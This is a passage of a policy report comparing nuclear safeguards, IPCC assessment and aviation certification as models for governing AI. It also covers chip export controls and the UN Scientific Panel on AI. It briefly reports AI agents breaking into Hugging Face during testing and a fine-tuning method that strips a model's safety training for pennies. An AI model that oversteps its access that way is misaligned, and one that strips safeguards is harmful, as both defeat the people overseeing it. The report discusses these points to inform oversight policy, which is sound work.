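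The next failure occurred inside the treaty. Iraq had accepted safeguards, and inspectors checked the material it declared, but it was running a secret weapons programme that came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, names two further shocks: South Africa's disclosure that it had built and dismantled a secret arsenal, and North Korea's refusal to cooperate. In 1993 the IAEA began work on ways to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. It could adopt some of them under its existing powers, but the others needed new legal authority, which a state grants by accepting the Additional Protocol of 1997. In 1992 suppliers also made full safeguards a condition of major nuclear sales, though they waived that condition for India in 2008.

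In 2005, the IAEA found another weakness in the lighter agreements it offered to states with little nuclear material. It revised the standard text, but reported that 15 states still had the old version at the end of 2024.

The Additional Protocol was in force in 144 states by June 2025 (IAEA, 2025). But at the end of 2024, 47 states, about a quarter of all countries without nuclear weapons, had a comprehensive safeguards agreement and no Additional Protocol, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

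This record is mildly encouraging for AI, because it shows that states can improve a partial system. But that system already had members, a budget and trained inspectors, and states improved it after the exposure of a serious breach. If states waited for a breach like Iraq's before strengthening an AI regime, the regime might have less chance to recover.

### The same chain with chips

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that governments could regulate AI through its hardware, because they can detect, measure and withhold compute and only a few companies make the chips. Belfield, one of the co-authors, proposed institutions to do this in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). National regulators would supervise large training runs, and an International AI Agency would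 check the regulators. A Secure Chips Agreement would allow advanced chips only into countries whose rules the agency had certified.

| Step | Nuclear control | Compute version |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring | States report material and plant designs | Companies report large training runs and data centres to their governments |
| Counting | Inspectors count or measure material | A register lists every advanced chip, and auditors check a random sample |
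| Setting a threshold | Significant quantity | An amount of training compute, such as 10²⁶ arithmetic operations |
| Detecting misuse | Seals, cameras, environmental samples | Usage reports, data-centre inspections, tests built into chips |
| Responding | IAEA board, then Security Council | Regulators halt the run, and the offender may lose access to chips |
| Restricting supply | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Secure Chips Agreement |

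The strongest match is in the small number of suppliers. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Chips should also be easier to count than much of the material in the nuclear industry, because each chip is a separate, identifiable item, like a fuel assembly, whereas the amount of nuclear material left in pipes has to be estimated.

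Detecting misuse is harder. A chip gives off nothing as distinctive as a particle of enriched uranium, so a hidden one is difficult to find. Very large data centres are easier to spot because they draw so much power. Belfield thought in 2024 that the biggest training run of 2030 might need five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Several smaller sites would be harder to spot, and he concedes that the approach weakens if developers learn to spread training across them or find algorithms that need much less compute.

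He describes a test, proposed by another researcher, for chips that an auditor already knows about. The auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. This shows whether a chip is in use, but not what it is computing. The test also cannot cover chips missing from the register. In nuclear terms, it checks whether a declaration is correct but not whether it is complete, which is the gap that Iraq exploited.

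Plutonium is also a stock, so an inspector can check whether 8 kg of it is missing, whereas compute is a rate of work, so a small cluster can do as much as a large one if it runs for long enough. At full theoretical speed, 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a widely used AI processor, would need about five months to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than four years to perform 10²⁶, while 150,000 of them would reach 10²⁶ in about eight days. Real training runs are slower, but any limit on chips still depends on an assumption about how long an undeclared run could go unnoticed.

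The deepest difference between plutonium and AI models is probably that models can be copied. A state that uses its plutonium in one bomb has to produce more for the next. Once a developer has trained a model, anyone who obtains the weights can copy them at almost no cost, and the chips can go back to lawful work. An inspector who finds the training run a month late has evidence of a breach but no material to recover.

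Nuclear-style control also needs a bargain that gives states a reason to join. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz reviews, would commit participating states to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits and withholding key inputs from countries outside the scheme. Like the Secure Chips Agreement, it uses access to hardware as the reward for joining. This could work well for countries that cannot make advanced chips and have nobody else to buy them from. It offers less to China, which is building its own industry, and nothing to a government that believes advanced AI will decide its military security. Nuclear alliances gave some states a reason to go without nuclear weapons, and nobody has proposed a convincing equivalent for AI. Hatz also reports the criticism that a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality, as critics say the nuclear regime did.

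### Export controls at the end of 2026

Supplier control is the part of this model that already exists, and the United States largely runs it, without a treaty or international inspectors. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips companies may export, and in 2026 it loosened one rule and tightened another.

In January, BIS loosened its controls on selling chips such as Nvidia's H200, which is powerful but not the company's best, to buyers in China. It had presumed that it would refuse licences for these sales, and now decides case by case (Federal Register, 2026). The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips, and the buyer must screen customers who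 would use them remotely. None of these conditions gives inspectors a standing right to visit the buyer's data centre, although BIS does carry out some checks abroad with the host government's consent.

A nuclear inspectorate starts from an inventory, but the public record does not provide one for the AI chips approved for export to China. It is hard to tell how many have arrived. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) cites records, released by a congressional committee in November, showing that companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China and that 150,000 of the approved chips were for the technology company Tencent. In July, however, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*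 (2026). Chinese restrictions are part of the reason. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) cites an August filing in which Nvidia said that the Chinese government had restricted some H200 sales.

Beijing's restrictions also matter for Belfield's proposed bargain, which assumes that governments want American-designed chips enough to accept conditions. Chinese companies evidently want them, but their government was willing to turn some away.

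BIS tightened its controls on 16 November with a rule on remote access. Until then a Chinese company could rent computing power from a data centre in, say, Malaysia without importing anything. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence for chips going to any data centre that will give companies from China and certain other countries more computing power than the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that overseas data centres serving Chinese customers must identify their end users. This brings the rule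 closer to safeguards, since it concerns who uses the chips after delivery. But the information goes to one government, which is also the main supplier and a rival of the country it is watching.

BIS used the same rule to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's export-control framework of January 2025, which the agency had never enforced. The controls have therefore changed direction several times in two years.

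Sastry and colleagues expected people to evade controls by smuggling chips, using uncontrolled ones or renting chips through the cloud, as Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Gomes cites a case in which the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded to members of Congress that some chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

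Prosecutors and congressional questioning exposed these diversions, which routine accounting might have caught earlier. A pending bill, the Chip Security Act, would provide some of that accounting by requiring advanced processors to report their location. Another, the Match Act, would address cooperation among suppliers by pressing allies to stop servicing Chinese chip-making tools. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group included the Soviet Union from the start, whereas these measures target the other leading AI power. Huang has an obvious financial interest in arguing that cutting China off will only strengthen its chipmakers, but the nuclear suppliers faced the same problem whenever a customer could build its own plant.

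### What counting chips cannot show

Even if all these gaps closed and an inspectorate knew where each advanced chip was and what it was doing, it would not know whether any particular model was dangerous.

A significant quantity is a crude measure, but it is physically tied to the danger, since a state may be able to build a bomb with 8 kg of plutonium but not with a few grams. Training compute is tied much more loosely to danger. Belfield acknowledges that compute is a proxy, which governments use because they often learn what a model can do only after a company has trained or even released it. Regulators can use a compute threshold to choose which models to examine, which is useful when only a handful of companies can cross it, but they still have to examine those models to find out how dangerous they are.

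The proxy also doesn't account for what happens after training. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a commercial model's safety training with as few as ten chosen examples, for less than $0.20. A change that small falls far below any compute threshold, including the 10²⁵ training operations above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Trained models are also getting cheaper to run. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of matching the performance of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in two years.

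This evidence is limited, because removing a model's refusals exposes abilities it already had, and creating a more capable model still takes a great deal of compute. Chip controls might therefore delay a dangerous ability from reaching a given country but do little to contain it afterwards. Gomes would respond by building checks into the hardware, for instance by capping the work a chip can do unless it proves what it is running. Those checks would show how much computing someone did, and perhaps with which software, but not what the resulting model could do.

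To learn that, someone has to test the model. Belfield's own design includes independent evaluations and, eventually, a regulator's approval before release. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test leading models, but the former UN official Gabriel Accascina notes that they do so through voluntary agreements with the developers and that no multilateral body has similar access. He suggests that the UN start with a small evaluation unit and ask the laboratories to extend those agreements to it. The US government used export controls in 2026 to suspend one of Anthropic's models, which shows that it can also act on a model directly. But such a decision needs evidence about the model, and evaluators now get much of theirs only because the companies agree to give them access.

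## What does IPCC-style assessment need in order to change decisions?

Before a regulator can act on evidence about AI, someone has to gather it, weigh it and tell governments how far they can rely on it. Combined designs usually give this job to a body modelled on the IPCC. This is the least controversial part to borrow, and the UN has already built such a body for AI, so the two can be compared.

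### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC's member governments nominate experts to draft a report's outline, then approve the outline in a plenary session. Governments and observer organisations also nominate authors. The bureau, a group of scientists whom the governments elect, chooses among the nominees and tries to balance disciplines and regions.

IPCC authors draft a report from published research. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. For the physical-science volume of the sixth assessment, which came out in August 2021, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 publications and responded to about 78,000 comments. The IPCC publishes the comments with the authors' replies, so a critic can look up how an objection was answered.

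The summary for policymakers, the short part that ministers and journalists actually read, comes last. Delegates from member governments must approve it line by line, and the whole process typically takes five to seven years, as Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. Chapter authors attend the approval session and can refuse wording that their chapters do not support, so a government may be able to soften or block a sentence but will struggle to insert a false one.

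Much of the IPCC's authority comes from having governments approve its wording. In 1995 the delegates argued for a long time before settling on a "discernible" human influence on the climate. In 2021 they approved the word "unequivocal", with oil exporters among them. A government that has accepted a sentence in front of all the others can't easily dispute it at the next negotiation. Scientists working alone could have published the same sentence sooner, but without committing any government to it.

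The same rule makes the IPCC slow and, some say, timid. Pouget and colleagues mention the accusation that it has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. Review also takes time, and authors have to stop adding new papers some months before publication. The cut-off for the 2021 volume was the end of January, so a study accepted by a journal in February had to wait for the next cycle.

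### What the IPCC could count on

Climate scientists had a large literature to assess because most of them work in universities and public institutes, where their careers depend on publishing. Much of their data was also open. Weather services have exchanged observations across borders for more than a century, and anyone can download the carbon dioxide record kept at Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958.

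Open data matters most when a company would rather not share what it knows. Exxon's own scientists made fairly accurate projections of global warming from the late 1970s, while the company played up doubts in public. This delayed political action, but outsiders still reached the same conclusions because they could study the same atmosphere.

The climate also changes slowly compared with a report cycle, so a good estimate of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide causes is still useful six years later.

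Finally, the IPCC has had a climate convention to receive its findings since 1992. The convention's members meet every year and have a standing body for scientific advice. They also have to report their emissions, which they calculate with methods the IPCC wrote. This is probably the IPCC's most direct effect on what governments do, and it depends on the treaty's reporting requirement.

The effect of an IPCC assessment depends heavily on who receives it, as the 2018 report on 1.5°C shows. Negotiators in Paris had asked for the report in 2015, and the IPCC delivered it in under three years. At the December 2018 climate conference, which worked by consensus, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a text that would have "welcomed" it. Britain had a climate law, a statutory adviser and a government willing to use both. The government had asked the adviser to reconsider the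 national target in light of the report, and by June 2019 net zero emissions by 2050 was law.

### What an assessment leaves undone

The IPCC cannot make governments act on its findings, so emissions are the obvious test of its influence. It published its first full assessment in 1990 and four more by 2019, and it estimates that annual global greenhouse gas emissions rose by about 54% over that period.

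The reports may still have had an effect. Nobody knows what emissions would have been without them, and the IPCC estimates that climate policies now avoid several billion tonnes of emissions a year. But climate policy is only a partial precedent for a combined design in which an assessment body is supposed to create the agreement that an inspectorate needs. The convention that the first report helped to produce contained no binding cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did, but only for richer countries, and the United States never ratified it.

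Expert assessment worked better and faster for ozone than for climate. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 contains both the rules and the expert panels in a single treaty. It requires its members to reconsider their controls at least every four years based on expert assessments, and gives the experts a year to report. One panel, on technology and economics, also reports annually and answers specific questions from governments. The experts themselves settle the text of the reports. The first panels reported in 1989, and in June 1990 governments agreed to end production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 2000, where the original treaty had only required halving it. Two years later they moved the date for richer countries to 1996.

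The Montreal Protocol's assessment panels had an easier job than the IPCC because they assessed a limited list of chemicals, industry engineers on the technology panel knew which substitutes worked, and manufacturers could make money from those substitutes. The panels' speed explains only part of the result, but they do show that an assessment can be authoritative without line-by-line approval, at least when a treaty's members are waiting for the answer.

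| | Who has the last word on the text | How often | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments approve the summary line by line | Every five to seven years, with special reports in between | The climate convention |
| Ozone panels | The experts | At least every four years, with yearly technical reports | The members of the Montreal Protocol |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair and writers | About once a year | AI summits |
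| UN Scientific Panel on AI | Its 40 members, by broad consensus | Yearly, with shorter briefs | The Global Dialogue on AI Governance |

### The International AI Safety Report

The first IPCC-style assessment of AI began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the British government, supported by 28 countries and the EU, commissioned a report on the science of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

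The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) covers the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over the content. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. Planning ran from February to July 2025, and the report came out about a year after planning began.

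They could work at that pace because governments advise on the text but do not approve it. Pouget and colleagues admired the interim version but listed its trade-offs. It covered only advanced general-purpose systems, leaving out tools such as facial recognition. It also covered only risks, although many countries care at least as much about benefits. The Irish adviser published a short dissent about the report's "excessively negative" tone. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and Britain alone had set the rules, which gave the chair full editorial control. The writers also had no way to use confidential company data.

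The report goes to a series of summits, held so far in Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, rather than to a treaty body. The summits' declarations are not binding. A regulator may still find the report useful, but no government has to respond to it.

Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single process could be fast, rigorous and politically accepted at once, so they recommended two. An independent group of scientists would assess the risks of advanced AI every year. The UN would produce a broader report every few years, with governments closely involved as they are in the IPCC. Pouget and colleagues warned that a UN report led only by scientists might dilute the discussion of risk and still lack the legitimacy that government involvement brings.

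### The UN's own panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created something close to what they had warned against, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is supposed to be independent of governments and to report every year. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for 134 developing countries, describes the bargaining in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. His side wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, and more say in nominating experts. The Global North opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution that did not say how the Panel would settle its procedures.

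The Secretary-General chose 40 candidates from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. No country has more than two members. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The Panel may not cover military uses of AI. The UN provides a secretariat but does not review or approve the findings.

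Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finished a preliminary report in three months and published it on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The Panel (2026) described an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to act. Part of the problem, it wrote, is that developers design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Without independent assessment of the kind that exists for medicines and aircraft, the Panel concluded, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

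The Panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument but acknowledged that it had found little evidence about whether they work. It also could not say how far AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic. A government might reasonably want answers to both questions before it spends money or restricts a company.

The Panel's findings reach governments through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created. The Panel must present its work at every session. The UN sent the report to all 193 member states before the first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In one respect this is a better start than the IPCC had, because the climate convention did not exist when the IPCC began work. But the Dialogue is a forum for discussion that can't make or enforce rules, and the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, opposes UN governance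 of AI.

Participants also had different priorities. In written submissions before Geneva, governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The co-chairs' summary, published in September, recorded continuing differences over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

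The second session, in New York in May 2027, has a slightly harder task. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the session's co-chairs must hold consultations to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a UN review of digital policy that September. This is the first time governments will have to agree on a text with the Panel's work available to them, though the text could still ignore that work.

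### Politics, company secrets and speed

Critics have questioned whether the UN Scientific Panel on AI is independent of governments and companies. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, accept that governments' line-by-line approval is the most serious threat to the IPCC's independence, but object that nobody has explained whether the Panel faces a similar problem. Its funders are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but the Panel has not said how much each gives or on what conditions, and it has not published its members' declarations of interest. Oweke points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. Dignum did not oppose the Panel's creation, having sat on the UN body that recommended it.

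The Panel's defenders can reply that it has stronger formal protection from governments than the IPCC, since no delegate can strike out a sentence. Ressa said that the members had also required a broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This is a fair answer to the worry about political interference, but it doesn't address another of Tucker and colleagues' complaints, that a panel with a mandate to document disagreement published a smooth consensus and noted only that members need not endorse every point. The IPCC handles this better. IPCC authors state their confidence in each main finding, and they use "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%.

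A minister who dislikes the Panel's findings can say that no government ever agreed to them. IPCC members can't say that about a summary for policymakers, because governments approve it. Leaving out government approval made the Panel faster and more independent, but it also made its reports easier to disown.

The evidence problem is harder to solve by changing procedures. Tucker and colleagues note that the Panel warns against relying on developers' self-assessments, yet relies heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or people close to them. The Panel could label such evidence more clearly, but it reviews existing research and cannot compel companies to disclose anything. If the best evidence about a new model stays inside the company that built it, a better method won't give the Panel access to it. This is partial fit of the second kind, because AI lacks the open data that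 the IPCC could rely on.

The two AI assessments are also not fully independent. The Panel cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for several central claims, including the evidence dilemma and the warning about developer goodwill, and Bengio leads both efforts. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if the reviews were separate.

The Panel reports much faster than the IPCC, though perhaps still not fast enough. It cites an estimate that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow three- to eight-fold between one annual report and the next. Over a five-year IPCC cycle, it would grow almost 400-fold even at the slower rate, although a projection that long is unreliable.

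The Panel's answer is to publish shorter briefs between reports. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had similarly suggested that working groups report every six months and issue extra reports on urgent topics as preliminary drafts. The first brief, published on 21 September 2026, covered an incident between May and July in which AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) broke into the online platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. In announcing the brief, the Panel said that stopping the agents was no assurance that people could reliably control more capable ones (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). It issued the brief as an "advance unedited version" so that leaders would have it during the General Assembly.

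Two months is very fast for an international scientific body, but Oweke notes that briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Some members were wary of how people would use the findings. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reports that, at an event the same day, Joëlle Barral, a member who works at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", and Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate.

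dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported that 22 countries declared on the day of the brief that AI must remain under human direction and control, and that Guterres noted their call to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Finland and Norway had led the work on the declaration before the brief came out, so the brief can hardly have caused it. But it gave the signatories scientific support for a position they already held, which is how governments often use assessments.

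A faster report still needs somebody who can act on it in the same year. The British response to the 1.5°C report suggests that national regulators and advisers may be better placed to act than the Dialogue, especially if the law requires them to consider the Panel's findings. But the Panel's own report suggests that few countries are ready, since most, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

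## What does aviation-style certification rest on, and does AI have it?

Most countries lack the experts to test an advanced AI model. Most could not test an airliner either, but they let foreign airliners land every day because governments accept one another's certificates. National authorities certify aircraft, airlines and pilots, while the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards and audits those authorities. People who call for an "ICAO for AI" sometimes mistakenly assume that ICAO approves aircraft itself.

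### Who certifies what

The 1944 convention lists the subjects on which ICAO sets standards, including airworthiness, pilot licensing and accident investigation. Industry experts have a large say in drafting the standards, as Julia Morse notes in Microsoft's volume, but governments approve the result. Under the convention's original text, a state may depart from a standard as long as it notifies ICAO, which then tells every other state.

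National authorities issue three main certificates.

- The authority in the manufacturer's country issues a type certificate for a design, after reviewing the calculations, ground tests and test flights.
- The country that registers an aircraft issues its certificate of airworthiness, which confirms that this particular aircraft matches the approved design and is fit to fly.
- An airline's home authority issues an operator certificate, after checking its maintenance, crew training and management.

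The convention obliges other states to accept an airworthiness certificate if the requirements behind it are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. An aircraft that fell short of a standard at certification must carry a full list of its shortcomings and may enter another country only with that country's permission. Recognition of new designs depends more on agreements between authorities. An importing authority usually reviews a foreign design itself, but it checks less if it trusts the authority that first approved the design.

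ICAO's audits are meant to justify that trust. By January 2025, ICAO had examined 187 of its 193 members, which together oversee 99% of international air traffic. Its auditors use a standard list of questions, and a state's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which they find it satisfactory. Some questions ask whether a state has the necessary laws and inspectors, and others whether the inspectors follow up on the problems they find. The most serious result, a "significant safety concern", means that a state is letting someone who doesn't meet the minimum requirements use a licence or certificate, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO sends the details to all its members, and each decides how to respond.

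States can refuse foreign airlines access because each has complete sovereignty over its own airspace, as ICAO has stressed in a statement on safety assessments. The convention also requires members to bar any airline that ICAO's Council has found in breach, but in practice states act on their own. Broderick's *FAA Modifies Foreign-Agency Audit Program* describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) added limits on airlines from countries that it flags for new safety concerns.

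ICAO audited Thailand in early 2015 and announced a significant safety concern that June. Japan and South Korea refused new Thai flights, and in December the FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which stopped its airlines from opening routes to the United States. Thailand replaced its aviation regulator and re-examined its airlines. ICAO lifted its safety concern in 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025.

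ICAO's own powers are much weaker. When Belarus forced a Ryanair flight to land in Minsk in 2021 and detained a journalist on board, ICAO said it was strongly concerned and called an urgent meeting of its Council. It could not close Belarusian airspace or impose any other penalty, according to UN News' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency*. The European Union moved to ban Belarusian airlines from its airspace and airports.

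### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows what happens when the first authority in the chain makes a mistake. This new version of Boeing's short-haul jet had larger engines that changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty reading could trigger it. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, and other authorities accepted it.

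American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to make certification findings on its behalf. During the MAX project, the agency handed most of the certification plans to Boeing's authorised staff. Boeing then raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers at the agency later told government auditors that they had not known. The FAA also let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

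Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a false sensor reading had triggered MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software. China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft on 11 March, and Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU followed on 12 March. Canada grounded it on 13 March, a few hours before the United States. The FAA, the US regulator, had told other authorities on 11 March that the aircraft was airworthy.

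Other states had recognized the FAA's certification, so its mistake spread around the world. Those states corrected the mistake before the FAA did, and they could act within days because the aircraft had to enter their airspace.

ICAO's audits did not reveal the problems with Boeing's 737 MAX before its two crashes. ICAO audited the United States in 2007, giving it a score of 91.13% according to a briefing on the ICAO website, and did not audit it again until July 2024. Boeing designed the MAX, the FAA certified it, and both crashes happened between those audits. The Express Tribune reported beforehand that the 2024 audit would involve 12 auditors from 10 countries and 790 questions. An audit like that might have found that the FAA supervised its delegates poorly, but it probably would not have found the problems with MCAS, because ICAO does not examine individual designs.

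Afterwards, other authorities trusted the FAA less. The EU's aviation safety agency insisted on reviewing the design changes itself and flew its own tests. The FAA cleared the MAX in November 2020 and the EU in January 2021, but Chinese airlines resumed flying it only in January 2023. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to check the assumptions behind critical systems before delegating their certification, and to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf. The FAA had also taken back the issuing of airworthiness certificates for each new MAX, though in 2025 it returned part of that work to Boeing. Delegation survived because an agency can hardly employ enough engineers to repeat all of a manufacturer's work.

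### What aviation can count on

Despite the 737 MAX crashes, flying on large airlines is very safe, partly because of certification. But certification depends on conditions that ICAO did not create and that exist only partly for AI.

A type certificate covers one fixed design, and the manufacturer needs approval for significant changes. AI developers change their models often and connect them to new tools that let them do new things. A regulator could certify one set of weights with a particular set of tools and require a new review for any major change. That would be practical for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, but of little use for one that anyone can download and alter, since altering a model can take as few as ten training examples, as in the fine-tuning experiment that Gomes cites.

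*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) responds to this problem by suggesting that certifiers emphasise lasting criteria, such as ethics training for developers, and adjust the technical criteria as the technology changes. Aviation regulators similarly certify airlines as organisations. But an airline's certificate is useful partly because its aircraft are certified separately, and a well-run AI company can still release a dangerous model.

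Aircraft engineers also know most of the ways in which an aircraft can fail, such as a pump stopping or a sensor freezing, and what happens in each case. The rules require that a failure likely to destroy an airliner be extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as about one in a billion flight hours. Even this method depends on its assumptions. MCAS was certified partly because Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a fault faster than they did. AI models have no comparable list of failures or agreed failure rate. A test can show that a model can help with a cyberattack, but if testers fail to get that help, a more skilful user might still succeed.

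When an aircraft crashes, the convention requires the country where the crash happened to hold an inquiry, and the country of registration may send observers. Later ICAO standards also let the country of design take part, and they require investigators to seek causes without assigning blame. In the United States the investigators belong to a separate agency from the FAA, so they can criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer. The EU and California require AI developers to report serious incidents, but neither has a permanent, independent investigator to establish and publish the causes.

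The need for capable authorities may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Only a few authorities certify large airliners, and the rest rely on them. AI could work the same way if Britain, the EU, the United States or China tested models thoroughly and other governments accepted the results. The Boeing 737 MAX case suggests that a country relying on others should want a second opinion, which Europe could provide in aviation because it builds airliners too. For AI, the United States and China have the most experience with leading models, but neither is likely to accept the other's verdict on a model it considers strategically important.

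The final condition is that airlines want to fly to many countries. An airliner arrives at a known time and place with its registration painted on the side, and the convention requires it to carry its certificate of airworthiness. An AI company can serve customers abroad without sending anything across a border for officials to inspect. Governments can still block a paid service or fine the company, which matters to a developer that wants European or American customers. They have much less control over a free model whose weights are already on other people's computers.

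### Certifying countries

The fullest attempt to adapt this system to AI is the jurisdictional certification scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023). An International AI Organization would certify states, not firms or AI projects, for compliance with international oversight standards, and national regulators would supervise the companies. States could ban imports of goods from uncertified jurisdictions if the goods or their supply chain incorporated AI, and could ban exports of specialised chips to those jurisdictions. States could be required to impose both bans in order to be certified.

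In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the scheme, Trager, Kreps and Harack explain how a few major states could start it by agreeing on minimum standards, setting up the organisation and using their trade policies to give others a reason to join. The scheme excludes systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes, much as the 1944 convention covers only civil aircraft.

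The scheme copies aviation's division of labour between an international body and national regulators, and it enforces its rules by restricting access to markets. That sanction seems the right thing to borrow, since it answers the usual complaint that ICAO cannot enforce anything. The scheme is stricter than aviation in one way. ICAO gives a state a score and leaves other states to respond, whereas members of the new organisation could lose their own certificates if they failed to apply the bans. This would reduce the temptation to overlook a friendly country's failings, but it would also make joining less attractive.

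AI certification would also rest on conditions that are only assumed. Members would need a standard that a regulator could apply to a model, which again raises the problems of changing designs and unknown failure modes. Their customs officers would also need to know whether an uncertified country's AI had helped to design a car or write its software, which they could not tell from the car itself. Trager and colleagues expect the regime to develop as states agree on risks and minimum standards, so it depends on an agreement that the assessment bodies have not yet produced.

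The scheme also needs the largest markets to join. If the United States and the EU both joined, most exporters would have to take it into account. If one stayed out, its developers could sell to a large home market without a certificate, and the remaining members would have to decide whether to ban goods from one of their main trading partners. Thailand had no such leverage in 2015. Like the bargain Belfield proposed, the chip ban would work best on countries that cannot make their own chips.

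Poor countries with weak regulators could also lose access without having done anything dangerous. Ho and colleagues propose that an international body help states meet its standards, which would soften this problem. But certifying that a state has good laws and trained inspectors would not show that each model was safe, since the United States had both when it approved the unsafe 737 MAX.

### Who checks frontier AI now

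No government has a general system for certifying frontier models before release. Several arrangements do part of what such a system would do, and the table compares them with aircraft design approval.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Against what standard | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft type certificate | National authority, partly through the manufacturer's staff | Published airworthiness rules | No certificate, so airlines cannot fly the aircraft |
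| Testing by the British and US institutes | Government scientists | The institutes' own tests, with no legal pass mark | The developer decides what to change |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The developer, then the European Commission | Duties in the Act, with a code of practice as a guide | Fines, or an order to restrict or withdraw the model |
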